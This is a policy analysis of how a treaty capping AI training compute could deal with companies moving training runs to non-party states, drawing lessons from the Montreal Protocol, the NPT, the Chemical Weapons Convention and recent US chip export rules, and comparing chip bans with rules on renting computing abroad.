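Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, reproduced in UNEP's *Control of trade with non-Parties*, restricts trade with non-parties in both directions. The original treaty mainly controlled chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties starting in January 1990, and exports to non-parties starting in January 1993, when the treaty's counting rule also began to penalise such exports. Later amendments added other chemicals, each with its own date.

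Under the article, the parties also listed products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and parties that accepted the list stopped importing those products from non-parties. They also had to decide by 1994 whether they could restrict products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they concluded that this was not feasible. Customs officers could find the gas in a refrigerator but had little to test in a finished circuit board. A model trained in N is more like the circuit board, because the model crosses the border while the computers used to train it stay in N.

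Article 4 requires each party to discourage the export to non-parties of technology for producing or using the controlled chemicals "to the fullest practicable extent". Each party must also refrain from providing new subsidies, credits, guarantees or insurance for exporting plants or equipment that would help produce them. A chemical company that wanted to move its CFC production to a non-party would therefore lose official support, but the article does not require its government to forbid the move. Neither rule applies to technology for recycling or replacing the chemicals.

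Paragraph 8 exempted a non-party from the trade bans if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the limits and had submitted data to prove it. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) found that the committee reviewing these claims had considered data from 22 states and accepted the data from 13 as sufficient. The exemption suits a treaty about total quantities, because a chemical does the same damage whether or not the state that releases it has signed. In a compute agreement, it would let N keep its trade if N observed the cap in its own data centres and opened its records, even if N refused to sign on principle.

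Paragraph 9 defines non-party status separately for each chemical. A state that joined the original treaty but rejected a later amendment is an outsider for the chemicals the amendment added. This rule became important again with the 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, which trap heat but do not damage the ozone layer. Fifty parties had not yet ratified that amendment when the World Trade Organization prepared *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*. A compute agreement that lowered its cap over time could similarly treat states that rejected the lower cap as outsiders with respect to that cap.

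### Does a transfer need a new owner?

The older texts use "transfer" to mean either that an item passes to a new owner or controller or that it crosses a border, and sometimes both meanings appear in one treaty. If A's company ships its own chips to its own building in N, it has made a transfer only in the second sense.

Article I of the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient. When the treaty was being negotiated, the United States already kept nuclear bombs in several allied countries in Europe. It argued that this was not a transfer, because American forces kept control of the weapons unless a war began. Russia relied on the same distinction in 2023 when it announced that it would station nuclear weapons in Belarus. The 1972 missile treaty had left no such gap for the systems it limited, because it banned deploying them abroad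 as well as transferring them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is less consistent about what counts as a transfer. Article I forbids the transfer of chemical weapons "to anyone", which the U.S. government takes to mean giving them to anyone else. The rule for Schedule 1 chemicals refers to transfers outside a party's territory, so the border matters as well as the recipient. The rule for Schedule 2 chemicals simply requires that parties transfer them only to other parties.

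Rautenbach and Kumar's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* describes how exporters and importers reported different quantities for the same trade in the annual figures of the Convention's members, partly because the members had not agreed on what "import" and "export" meant. In 2008 the members defined both as physical movement between places under different states' jurisdiction or control, excluding goods in transit. This definition ignores ownership, but the members adopted it "solely for the purposes of submitting declarations", so it doesn't settle what "transfer" means in the ban.

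National rules can define transfers more precisely. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)* (2006) treats a movement between two divisions of one company as a transfer and any movement to a facility abroad as an export, so a company could not avoid the rules by sending a chemical to itself. The Montreal Protocol reaches the same result more simply by banning imports and exports, without using the word "transfer" for this trade.

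The table applies each rule's wording to a company from a party state that has a site in a non-party state. "Item" means whatever the rule controls. In the last column, the item is already in the non-party state when the company starts to rent and use it.

| Rule | Act it restricts | Company ships the item to its own site | Company rents the item there |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article I | Transfer of weapons or of control over them | Not covered if control stays the same | Not covered |
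| NPT, Article III(2) | Providing items to a non-nuclear-weapon state | Unclear | Not covered |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 1 | Transfer outside a party's territory; production, possession or use outside the parties' territories | Covered | Covered, as use |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 2 | Transfer to, or receipt from, a non-party | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Montreal Protocol, Article 4 | Import and export | Covered | Not covered |

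The running example belongs in the last column, where only the Schedule 1 rule applies.

### The clause that bans work abroad

The Schedule 1 rule covers rented items because it restricts use as well as trade. It forbids parties to make, obtain, keep or use these chemicals anywhere except on the territory of a state that has joined the Convention. A party's government laboratory could not make sarin for research in a non-party state, even if that state gave permission, the ingredients were bought there, and the amount would be lawful at home. A compute agreement could apply similar wording to computers used for large training runs.

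According to the U.S. government, this clause was meant to keep such dangerous chemicals from spreading to non-parties, so even it was not mainly a response to parties that moved their work abroad. The clause also binds states, and the Convention's duty to legislate for conduct abroad does not extend to companies.

According to the U.S. government's analysis, the negotiators could not agree on whether a state "controls" a chemical agent if the company that developed it is partly owned by that state but located in another party's territory. They avoided the question by applying jurisdiction and control to places instead of objects. Each party must therefore deal with chemical weapons in any place it controls, such as a military base abroad, and with any weapons it owns or possesses elsewhere. Computers that a private company rents in N would meet neither test, since A neither owns them nor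 controls the building.

The other transfer rules could hamper a party's work abroad only indirectly. A company making a Schedule 2 product at its own plant in a non-party could not send the ingredients there or bring the product home. But the rules would not stop the company if the non-party had the ingredients and bought the product, so their effect depends on how much the non-party still has to import.

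### Did the bans bring states in?

All three regimes grew to include nearly every state. The Chemical Weapons Convention had 87 parties when it entered into force in 1997 and 193 by the time Rautenbach and Kumar wrote. About two dozen states signed the Montreal Protocol on its first day in 1987, and by 2009 every state in the world had ratified it. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Trade rules did not necessarily cause this growth, because treaties without such rules have also become nearly universal.

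The best-known argument that trade restrictions lead states to join a treaty comes from the ozone regime. Victor wrote that the threat of trade restrictions "helps explain why so many countries have joined". The economist Scott Barrett went further, arguing in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the threat was central to the treaty's success. Once the treaty covered most of the market, a state outside it lost its suppliers and customers, and its losses grew as more states joined. Barrett also thought that payments were needed to bring in poorer countries.

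Others give most of the credit to those payments. China and India refused to join the original treaty, which offered developing countries little money. In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay for the change to other chemicals, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries below a set level of consumption also got ten extra years to phase out the main chemicals. The timing fits both this explanation and the trade explanation, because the export ban was due to begin in January 1993.

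A later episode shows the influence of money more directly. Mauritania, which had already joined, repeatedly failed to report its consumption of the controlled chemicals. A committee recommended withdrawing the status that entitled it to funding, and according to Victor, Mauritania submitted the data within days. Reporting data requires little of a government, however, so the case does not show whether money would persuade one to give up a valuable industry.

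The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade rules visibly affected at least one large producer. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the American chemical industry campaigned for the Convention and warned that staying out could cost it up to $600 million a year in sales. Opponents disputed the figure, but the Senate approved the treaty days before it entered into force. Rautenbach and Kumar, who worked for the OPCW, write that the trade measures effectively promoted universal membership, though they don't compare the outcome with what would have happened without the measures.

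The states that stayed outside mostly had strong security reasons. Egypt and North Korea did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Israel signed but did not ratify. Syria stayed outside through thirteen years of the Schedule 2 ban and joined in 2013 only after the sarin attack on Ghouta, when the United States was threatening military strikes. The nuclear regime was similar. Supply restrictions contributed to a uranium shortage that left Indian power reactors running well below capacity by 2008, but India had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998 and did not sign the NPT.

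This evidence suggests that a compute agreement's trade rules would work best on states that want ordinary commerce. A country that hosts data centres for profit is one of these, and it might join the agreement or admit inspectors to keep its suppliers. A government that saw AI as essential to its security would probably stay out despite the trade restrictions, and it might welcome a foreign company whose model it could copy.

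### What the controls missed

A list of controlled items leaves out their substitutes and less obvious ingredients. Between 2002 and 2006, Germany permitted exports to Syria of more than 100 tonnes of chemicals, including hydrogen fluoride, that have ordinary industrial uses but can also help make sarin. None was on the Chemical Weapons Convention's Schedules, so the ban on Schedule 2 trade did not apply. The German government said it knew of no evidence that Syria had used them in weapons.

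The most serious failure in the nuclear field was the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to a European uranium enrichment company, and took home designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Pakistan used the designs to build a plant that no inspector could visit, and relied heavily on parts bought from European firms. Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so Article III(2) did not require it to withhold supplies.

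Much of A.Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network operated inside states that belonged to the NPT. Its middlemen included Swiss, German and British businessmen, it traded through Dubai, and a factory in Malaysia made thousands of centrifuge components for Libya. Malaysia and Libya were both parties to the treaty. Members had promised to control nuclear supplies, but some had weak export laws, and the network split its orders so that individual parts looked harmless. In October 2003, German and Italian authorities diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying components. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December.

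The network resembles the running example more closely than the trade bans do, because people from party states moved work to places where nobody was checking it. In response, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004. It requires every state, including those that never joined the treaties, to have effective export controls over materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to prohibit private groups from acquiring such weapons. Each government writes and enforces its own laws to meet these requirements.

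## Would refusing AI chips to non-party states stop the practice?

A ban on supplying AI chips to non-party states would not by itself stop a company in A from using computers in N, because N may already have enough chips or find other ways to get them. How much harder the ban would make the practice depends on how many chips the company needs, and therefore on the agreement's limit.

### How a low limit weakens a ban

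At the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, an H100 performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. To finish the foreign share in 100 days, the company therefore needs

1.6 × 10²⁴ ÷ (8.6 × 10¹⁹ × 100) ≈ 190 H100s.

At 2025 prices, they would cost some $6 million to buy. If the company could wait a year, about 50 would be enough.

The number of chips rises in proportion to the limit. The table assumes the company always exceeds the limit by the same factor as in the running example, so the foreign share is 1.6 times the limit. The last column compares the result with the 20.2 million AI chips in the worldwide count that Koopmanschap and Barten use.

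| Limit per run (FLOP) | Draft with this limit | H100s needed abroad for 100 days | Share of the world's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | 190 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 1,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10²⁶ | None of these drafts | 19,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10²⁷ | *A Narrow Path*; Aguirre | 190,000 | 1 in 100 |

If a ban kept 99.9 per cent of the world's chips out of non-party states, about 20,000 would still get through, enough for the foreign share in every row but the last. Fewer chips are needed to defeat the ban when the limit is lower, so the cautious limit that Scher and colleagues chose leaves a chip ban almost no room for error.

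The problem would also grow over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. If an agreement set its limit at 10²⁶ FLOP and lowered it to keep pace, the limit would reach 10²⁴ in just over four years, and the number of chips needed abroad would fall from 19,000 to 190. The MIRI draft restricts research partly to slow this trend. MIRI intends these restrictions to apply to the parties' citizens and companies abroad, but they would not bind a non-party state's own researchers.

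Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about transfer controls. They argue that the controls do not stop working at any particular cluster size, because a few known factories make all the new chips and the parties could track each chip from there. As limits are lowered, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail before transfer controls do, though they concede that small quantities are easier to steal, for example in transit. Their argument is persuasive for new chips. But their scheme also requires existing chips to enter monitored facilities, and N has no obligation to put its chips there.

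### Chips already in non-party states

Most of the world's AI chips belong to a few American companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone held the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or computers they rented abroad.

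These figures show who owns the chips, but not where the chips are or who uses them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, large US companies often build data centres in other countries, and the data do not yet record the location of each owner's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a separate Epoch AI catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15 per cent of the world's chips. A chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft counts as Microsoft's, so the ownership data would not reveal that a company in A was renting computers in N.

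Even at a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the part of the run placed abroad would need fewer than 0.6 per cent of the 3.36 million chips that belong to smaller or unknown owners outside China. The stock is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so each year without a ban adds more chips that a later ban would not cover.

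MIRI counts on the chips in non-party states wearing out once supply stops. That would eventually limit very large projects, but it would take years, and the run in the example takes 100 days. Better training methods could also outweigh the loss. If half of N's chips failed over two years while the computation needed to train a model of a given ability fell to a ninth, N could train more than four times as many such models as before.

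### New exports and the AI Diffusion Rule

A ban would work best against new exports, because only a few companies control the supply chain. MIRI notes that US companies, mainly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the processors in a couple of plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three firms supply most of the fast memory the chips need. If these companies' home governments cooperated, they could cut off nearly all legal supply to N. Taiwan would probably need a special arrangement, like the one under which it accepts nuclear inspections, because many governments do not recognise it as a state.

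The United States came closest to limiting chips country by country with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025. The rule let close allies import chips fairly freely and kept restrictions on China and other states under US arms embargoes. It limited most other countries to 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) each for 2025 to 2027. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit was roughly 50,000 H100s per country.

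According to BIS's published answers to exporters, chips exported under an ordinary licence would count against the limit of the country that received them. A company approved as a "national" operator would instead have its own allowance in that country, and chips for approved "universal" operators would not count against the country's limit. If N had been subject to this rule, the computers that A's company rented there would normally have counted against N's limit and never against A's.

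Small orders were even easier to export. An exception described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* let exporters send up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, to a single recipient in an eligible country without a licence. That is nine times the number of chips the foreign share requires. The country limit would have allowed the foreign share in every row of the table except the last. American officials had larger AI projects in mind, and a chip ban would have to be much stricter to support a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

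The new administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry, partners and allies had protested its effects. BIS formally withdrew the rule in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the US government never enforced it. The episode therefore can't show whether country limits work, but it does show that even friendly governments resent them and that a supplier under commercial pressure may abandon them quickly.

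The United States has also both tightened and loosened its controls on chip sales to China. It still bans sales of its most advanced chips there, but a January 2026 rule set terms for licensing some others (Federal Register, 2026). Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. A treaty ban might have to last for decades, and exporters would have an interest in weakening it throughout.

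### Smuggling and purchases by subsidiaries

The best-known estimate of smuggling, by Grunewald and Fist, is that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China illegally in 2024. Epoch AI cites this estimate and stresses that it is uncertain, but notes several reports that smuggling continued in 2025, with shipments worth billions of dollars.

Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could bring in the millions of chips China would need to catch up with the large American companies. That is fairly good for US policy, which aims to preserve a lead. Under a compute agreement, the same smuggling would instead be judged by how many foreign shares it could supply. If all the smuggled chips were as fast as H100s (the A100 is slower), 100,000 of them would supply more than 500 foreign shares under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, about five under a limit of 10²⁶, and only about half of one under a limit of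 10²⁷.

Enforcement can be hard even when the authorities have a suspect. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and made on-site checks with Singapore's police in 2025, and the case is now criminal. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid upsetting relations with China. Parties to a compute agreement would be similarly tempted to delay enforcement whenever a smuggler came from a country they wanted to please.

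Some Chinese companies could buy chips through subsidiaries in other countries, so they did not need smugglers. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) reports a claim that these purchases totalled hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. It suggests that they could explain why shipments of AI chips to Malaysia rose 366 per cent after police began to act against smuggling, although Malaysia was also building data centres for other customers. If this explanation is right, much of the trade moved from smuggling to purchases through subsidiaries.

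The purchases exploited a gap in enforcement more than in the law. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, explained that companies headquartered in China had needed a licence since November 2023, wherever their subsidiaries were. But Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) points out that data centres that received chips without a valid licence may keep using them until further notice. A ban that governments start or enforce late leaves such chips in place.

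### Chips made outside the agreement

Whether non-party states could make their own chips depends largely on whether China joins. MIRI thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies were all parties, an outsider would find it virtually impossible to produce the most advanced AI hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today, though they expect this to change if the chips needed become simpler.

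If China stayed out of the agreement, a ban would strengthen its existing chip industry. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed, after tighter US controls halted Nvidia's official sales. Yet China's share of the world's computing power has fallen. The controls thus seem to have encouraged Chinese production, but not enough for it to keep pace with the rest of the world.

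In the running example, N's chips could be slower than Nvidia's. About 750 chips with a quarter of an H100's speed would be enough, if the company could get them. The company could also use products that a ban on AI chips would not cover. Most of the nodes that trained the Agora model had consumer-grade chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis. The Agora run was about a sixtieth the size of the foreign share, so nobody has yet shown that consumer chips would be practical at the larger scale.

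### The US rule on rented computers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally import an advanced American chip could often rent one in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed, for example, sold computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014. Like most of the older treaties on transfers, the US rules restricted the movement of equipment and included few provisions on its remote use.

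BIS narrowed this gap with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to give a company based in China, or in another state under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s). The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and a company counts as based in one of these states if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. A data centre that takes on such a customer after buying the chips also needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain one within 90 days or "face future export restrictions".

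BIS also added a general licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter limits on their own chip supplies.

This is the nearest real counterpart to the running example. China corresponds to A, the home of the company that directs the run, and Malaysia corresponds to N. But the rule comes from a third state, the United States, which supplied the chips. It cannot order a Chinese company to stop training models abroad, so it puts conditions on the hardware and relies on sellers and data centres to enforce them. A would have an easier task in a compute agreement because it could give orders to its own company.

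The US threshold of about 760 H100s would be far too high for the MIRI draft, because that many chips could perform 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, more than six times the draft's limit. The US rule adds up computing across "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It is unclear whether separate sites that exchange model updates every 20 minutes would meet that description. If they didn't, a company could rent just under the threshold at each of 25 sites and have nearly 19,000 H100s in total.

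The rule was two weeks old in early December 2026, so there is no evidence yet of its effects. BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027. Congress may also write controls on remote access into law. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to do so, and senators have proposed other bills on tracking chips and reviewing export licences.

### The costs of a ban

Some states would stay outside a compute agreement for reasons unrelated to large training runs. MIRI expects small countries to worry about the cost of monitoring, and Taiwan might want to join but be unable to. A chip ban would deprive hospitals, universities and companies in these states of hardware they meant to use harmlessly.

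Exemptions could reduce the harm, but they are hard to design. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show to users, from its rule on remote access. But Epoch AI notes that many recommender systems now run on large transformers, the type of model behind chatbots. Chips bought to recommend videos could therefore train a language model, and no inspector would have a right to check in N. An exemption by quantity would be easier to apply, but if every buyer could have 16 H100s, the company could assemble its foreign share by renting from 12 buyers.

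MIRI proposes compensating non-party states that join by sharing monitoring costs and giving them access to the parties' computing clusters. That is a reasonable offer to a state that can join but finds it expensive. The parties could also exempt a non-party that proved it was observing the limits, as the ozone treaty did, though N would then have to open its data centres to inspection.

The effect on rival chip industries is a more serious objection if China is outside the agreement. A ban might then delay the largest projects, but the parties would lose whatever influence they have as China's supplier. If China joined, few other states could build a competing industry soon, and the parties could slow those that tried by withholding chipmaking machines.

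A ban might also give N a reason to join, since membership would restore its supply of chips. Earlier regimes suggest that this works best on states that want ordinary trade. But a ban could discourage a country that earns money from hosting from joining. If no new chips reach non-party states, unmonitored computing there becomes scarcer, and companies that want to avoid the limit may pay more for it. N's data centre owners would then profit from N staying outside the agreement, at least until their chips wore out.

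A complete ban also leaves the parties with nothing further to withhold. Under the US rule, a foreign data centre can still buy chips but risks losing future supplies if it serves the wrong customers. The parties could similarly sell chips to N on condition that no buyer hosts runs above the cap for anyone. The threat of losing supplies would matter to a large data centre that regularly replaces its chips, but it might not matter to a small site that already had the 190 chips it needed.

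### Three alternatives

Refusing chips puts pressure on the host state, but in the running example the company in A decides to split the run. The table compares a chip ban with three measures the parties could use instead of it or alongside it.

| Measure | State it acts on | Does it apply to chips already in N? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse chips to N | Host only | No | Under a low limit, the company needs very few |
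| Forbid companies in party states to rent or own computing in N | Directing state | Yes | Secret rentals, and companies that move away |
| Allow them to use only inspected sites in N | Directing state, with an incentive for the host | Yes | N must admit inspectors |
| Offer N supervised computing in party states | Host only | No | A's company can carry on as before |

A rule that forbids A's companies to rent or own computing in N deals directly with the running example. It applies whether the chips in N are old, new, smuggled or locally made, and no one has to prove how many FLOP they performed. A can enforce it at home through contracts, accounts and fines. To cover subsidiaries, the rule can be based on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters, as in the US guidance of May 2026. A company could still rent in secret or leave A, but a chip ban has the same weaknesses, since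 it would not prevent secret rental of chips already in N.

Forbidding ownership as well as training could backfire. The large American cloud companies have data centres in many countries, and most of the work there may be unrelated to training. If they had to leave N, they might sell the buildings and chips to local owners, over whom no party has authority. It would be better to let them stay and make them responsible for what happens on their machines. A could require its cloud companies to identify every customer in N, much as data centres are expected to do under the US rule, and to refuse any run above the cap. Five companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so this duty would cover many foreign sites if the United States were a party. If N's privacy or contract law prevented this, A could forbid the companies to offer large-scale training there.

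The narrower rule would still need a small allowance for ordinary business. If a company could use 16 H100s in non-party states, it could add at most 0.14 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a run in 100 days. The allowance should apply to the company's total across all non-party states, because a company would get around a per-site limit by using more sites.

Allowing work only at inspected sites burdens honest companies less. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* describes a similar idea in the AI Diffusion Rule, under which a "universal" operator could obtain one authorisation to build data centres in most of the world if it followed the accompanying guidelines. BIS intended to vet the operator, but under a compute agreement inspectors would also need access to the building. The owner of a large data centre in N might accept inspectors to avoid losing customers from party states, even if N's government did not want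 to join the agreement. The government could still forbid the visits, and A's companies would then have to take their work elsewhere.

This arrangement would also let the parties relax the chip ban. They could supply chips to inspected sites in N and withhold them from the rest, so the sites open to A's companies would be the ones with modern equipment. But they would have to watch for chips moving from an inspected site to an uninspected one nearby, which is easier when a few hundred chips are enough.

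Party states could also offer N supervised computing on chips inside their borders, which would give N less reason to build its own data centres. MIRI would reserve such access for states that join the agreement, but the parties could extend it to N. Researchers in N could rent chips in A for medicine or agriculture, while inspectors checked that nobody used them for a prohibited run. The chips would stay in A, so A could switch them off if N's researchers broke the rules, whereas it can't recover chips it has sold. However, N would have less reason to join if it already had a benefit of membership. It might also distrust the offer, because A could cut off access during a dispute or look at sensitive data.

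Supervised access would not stop the company in A from using N, because the company already has lawful computing at home and goes to N because nobody counts the work there. If N's researchers moved their work to A, that could also free some of N's own chips for foreign customers. The parties would therefore need to restrict what their own companies do in N before offering supervised access.
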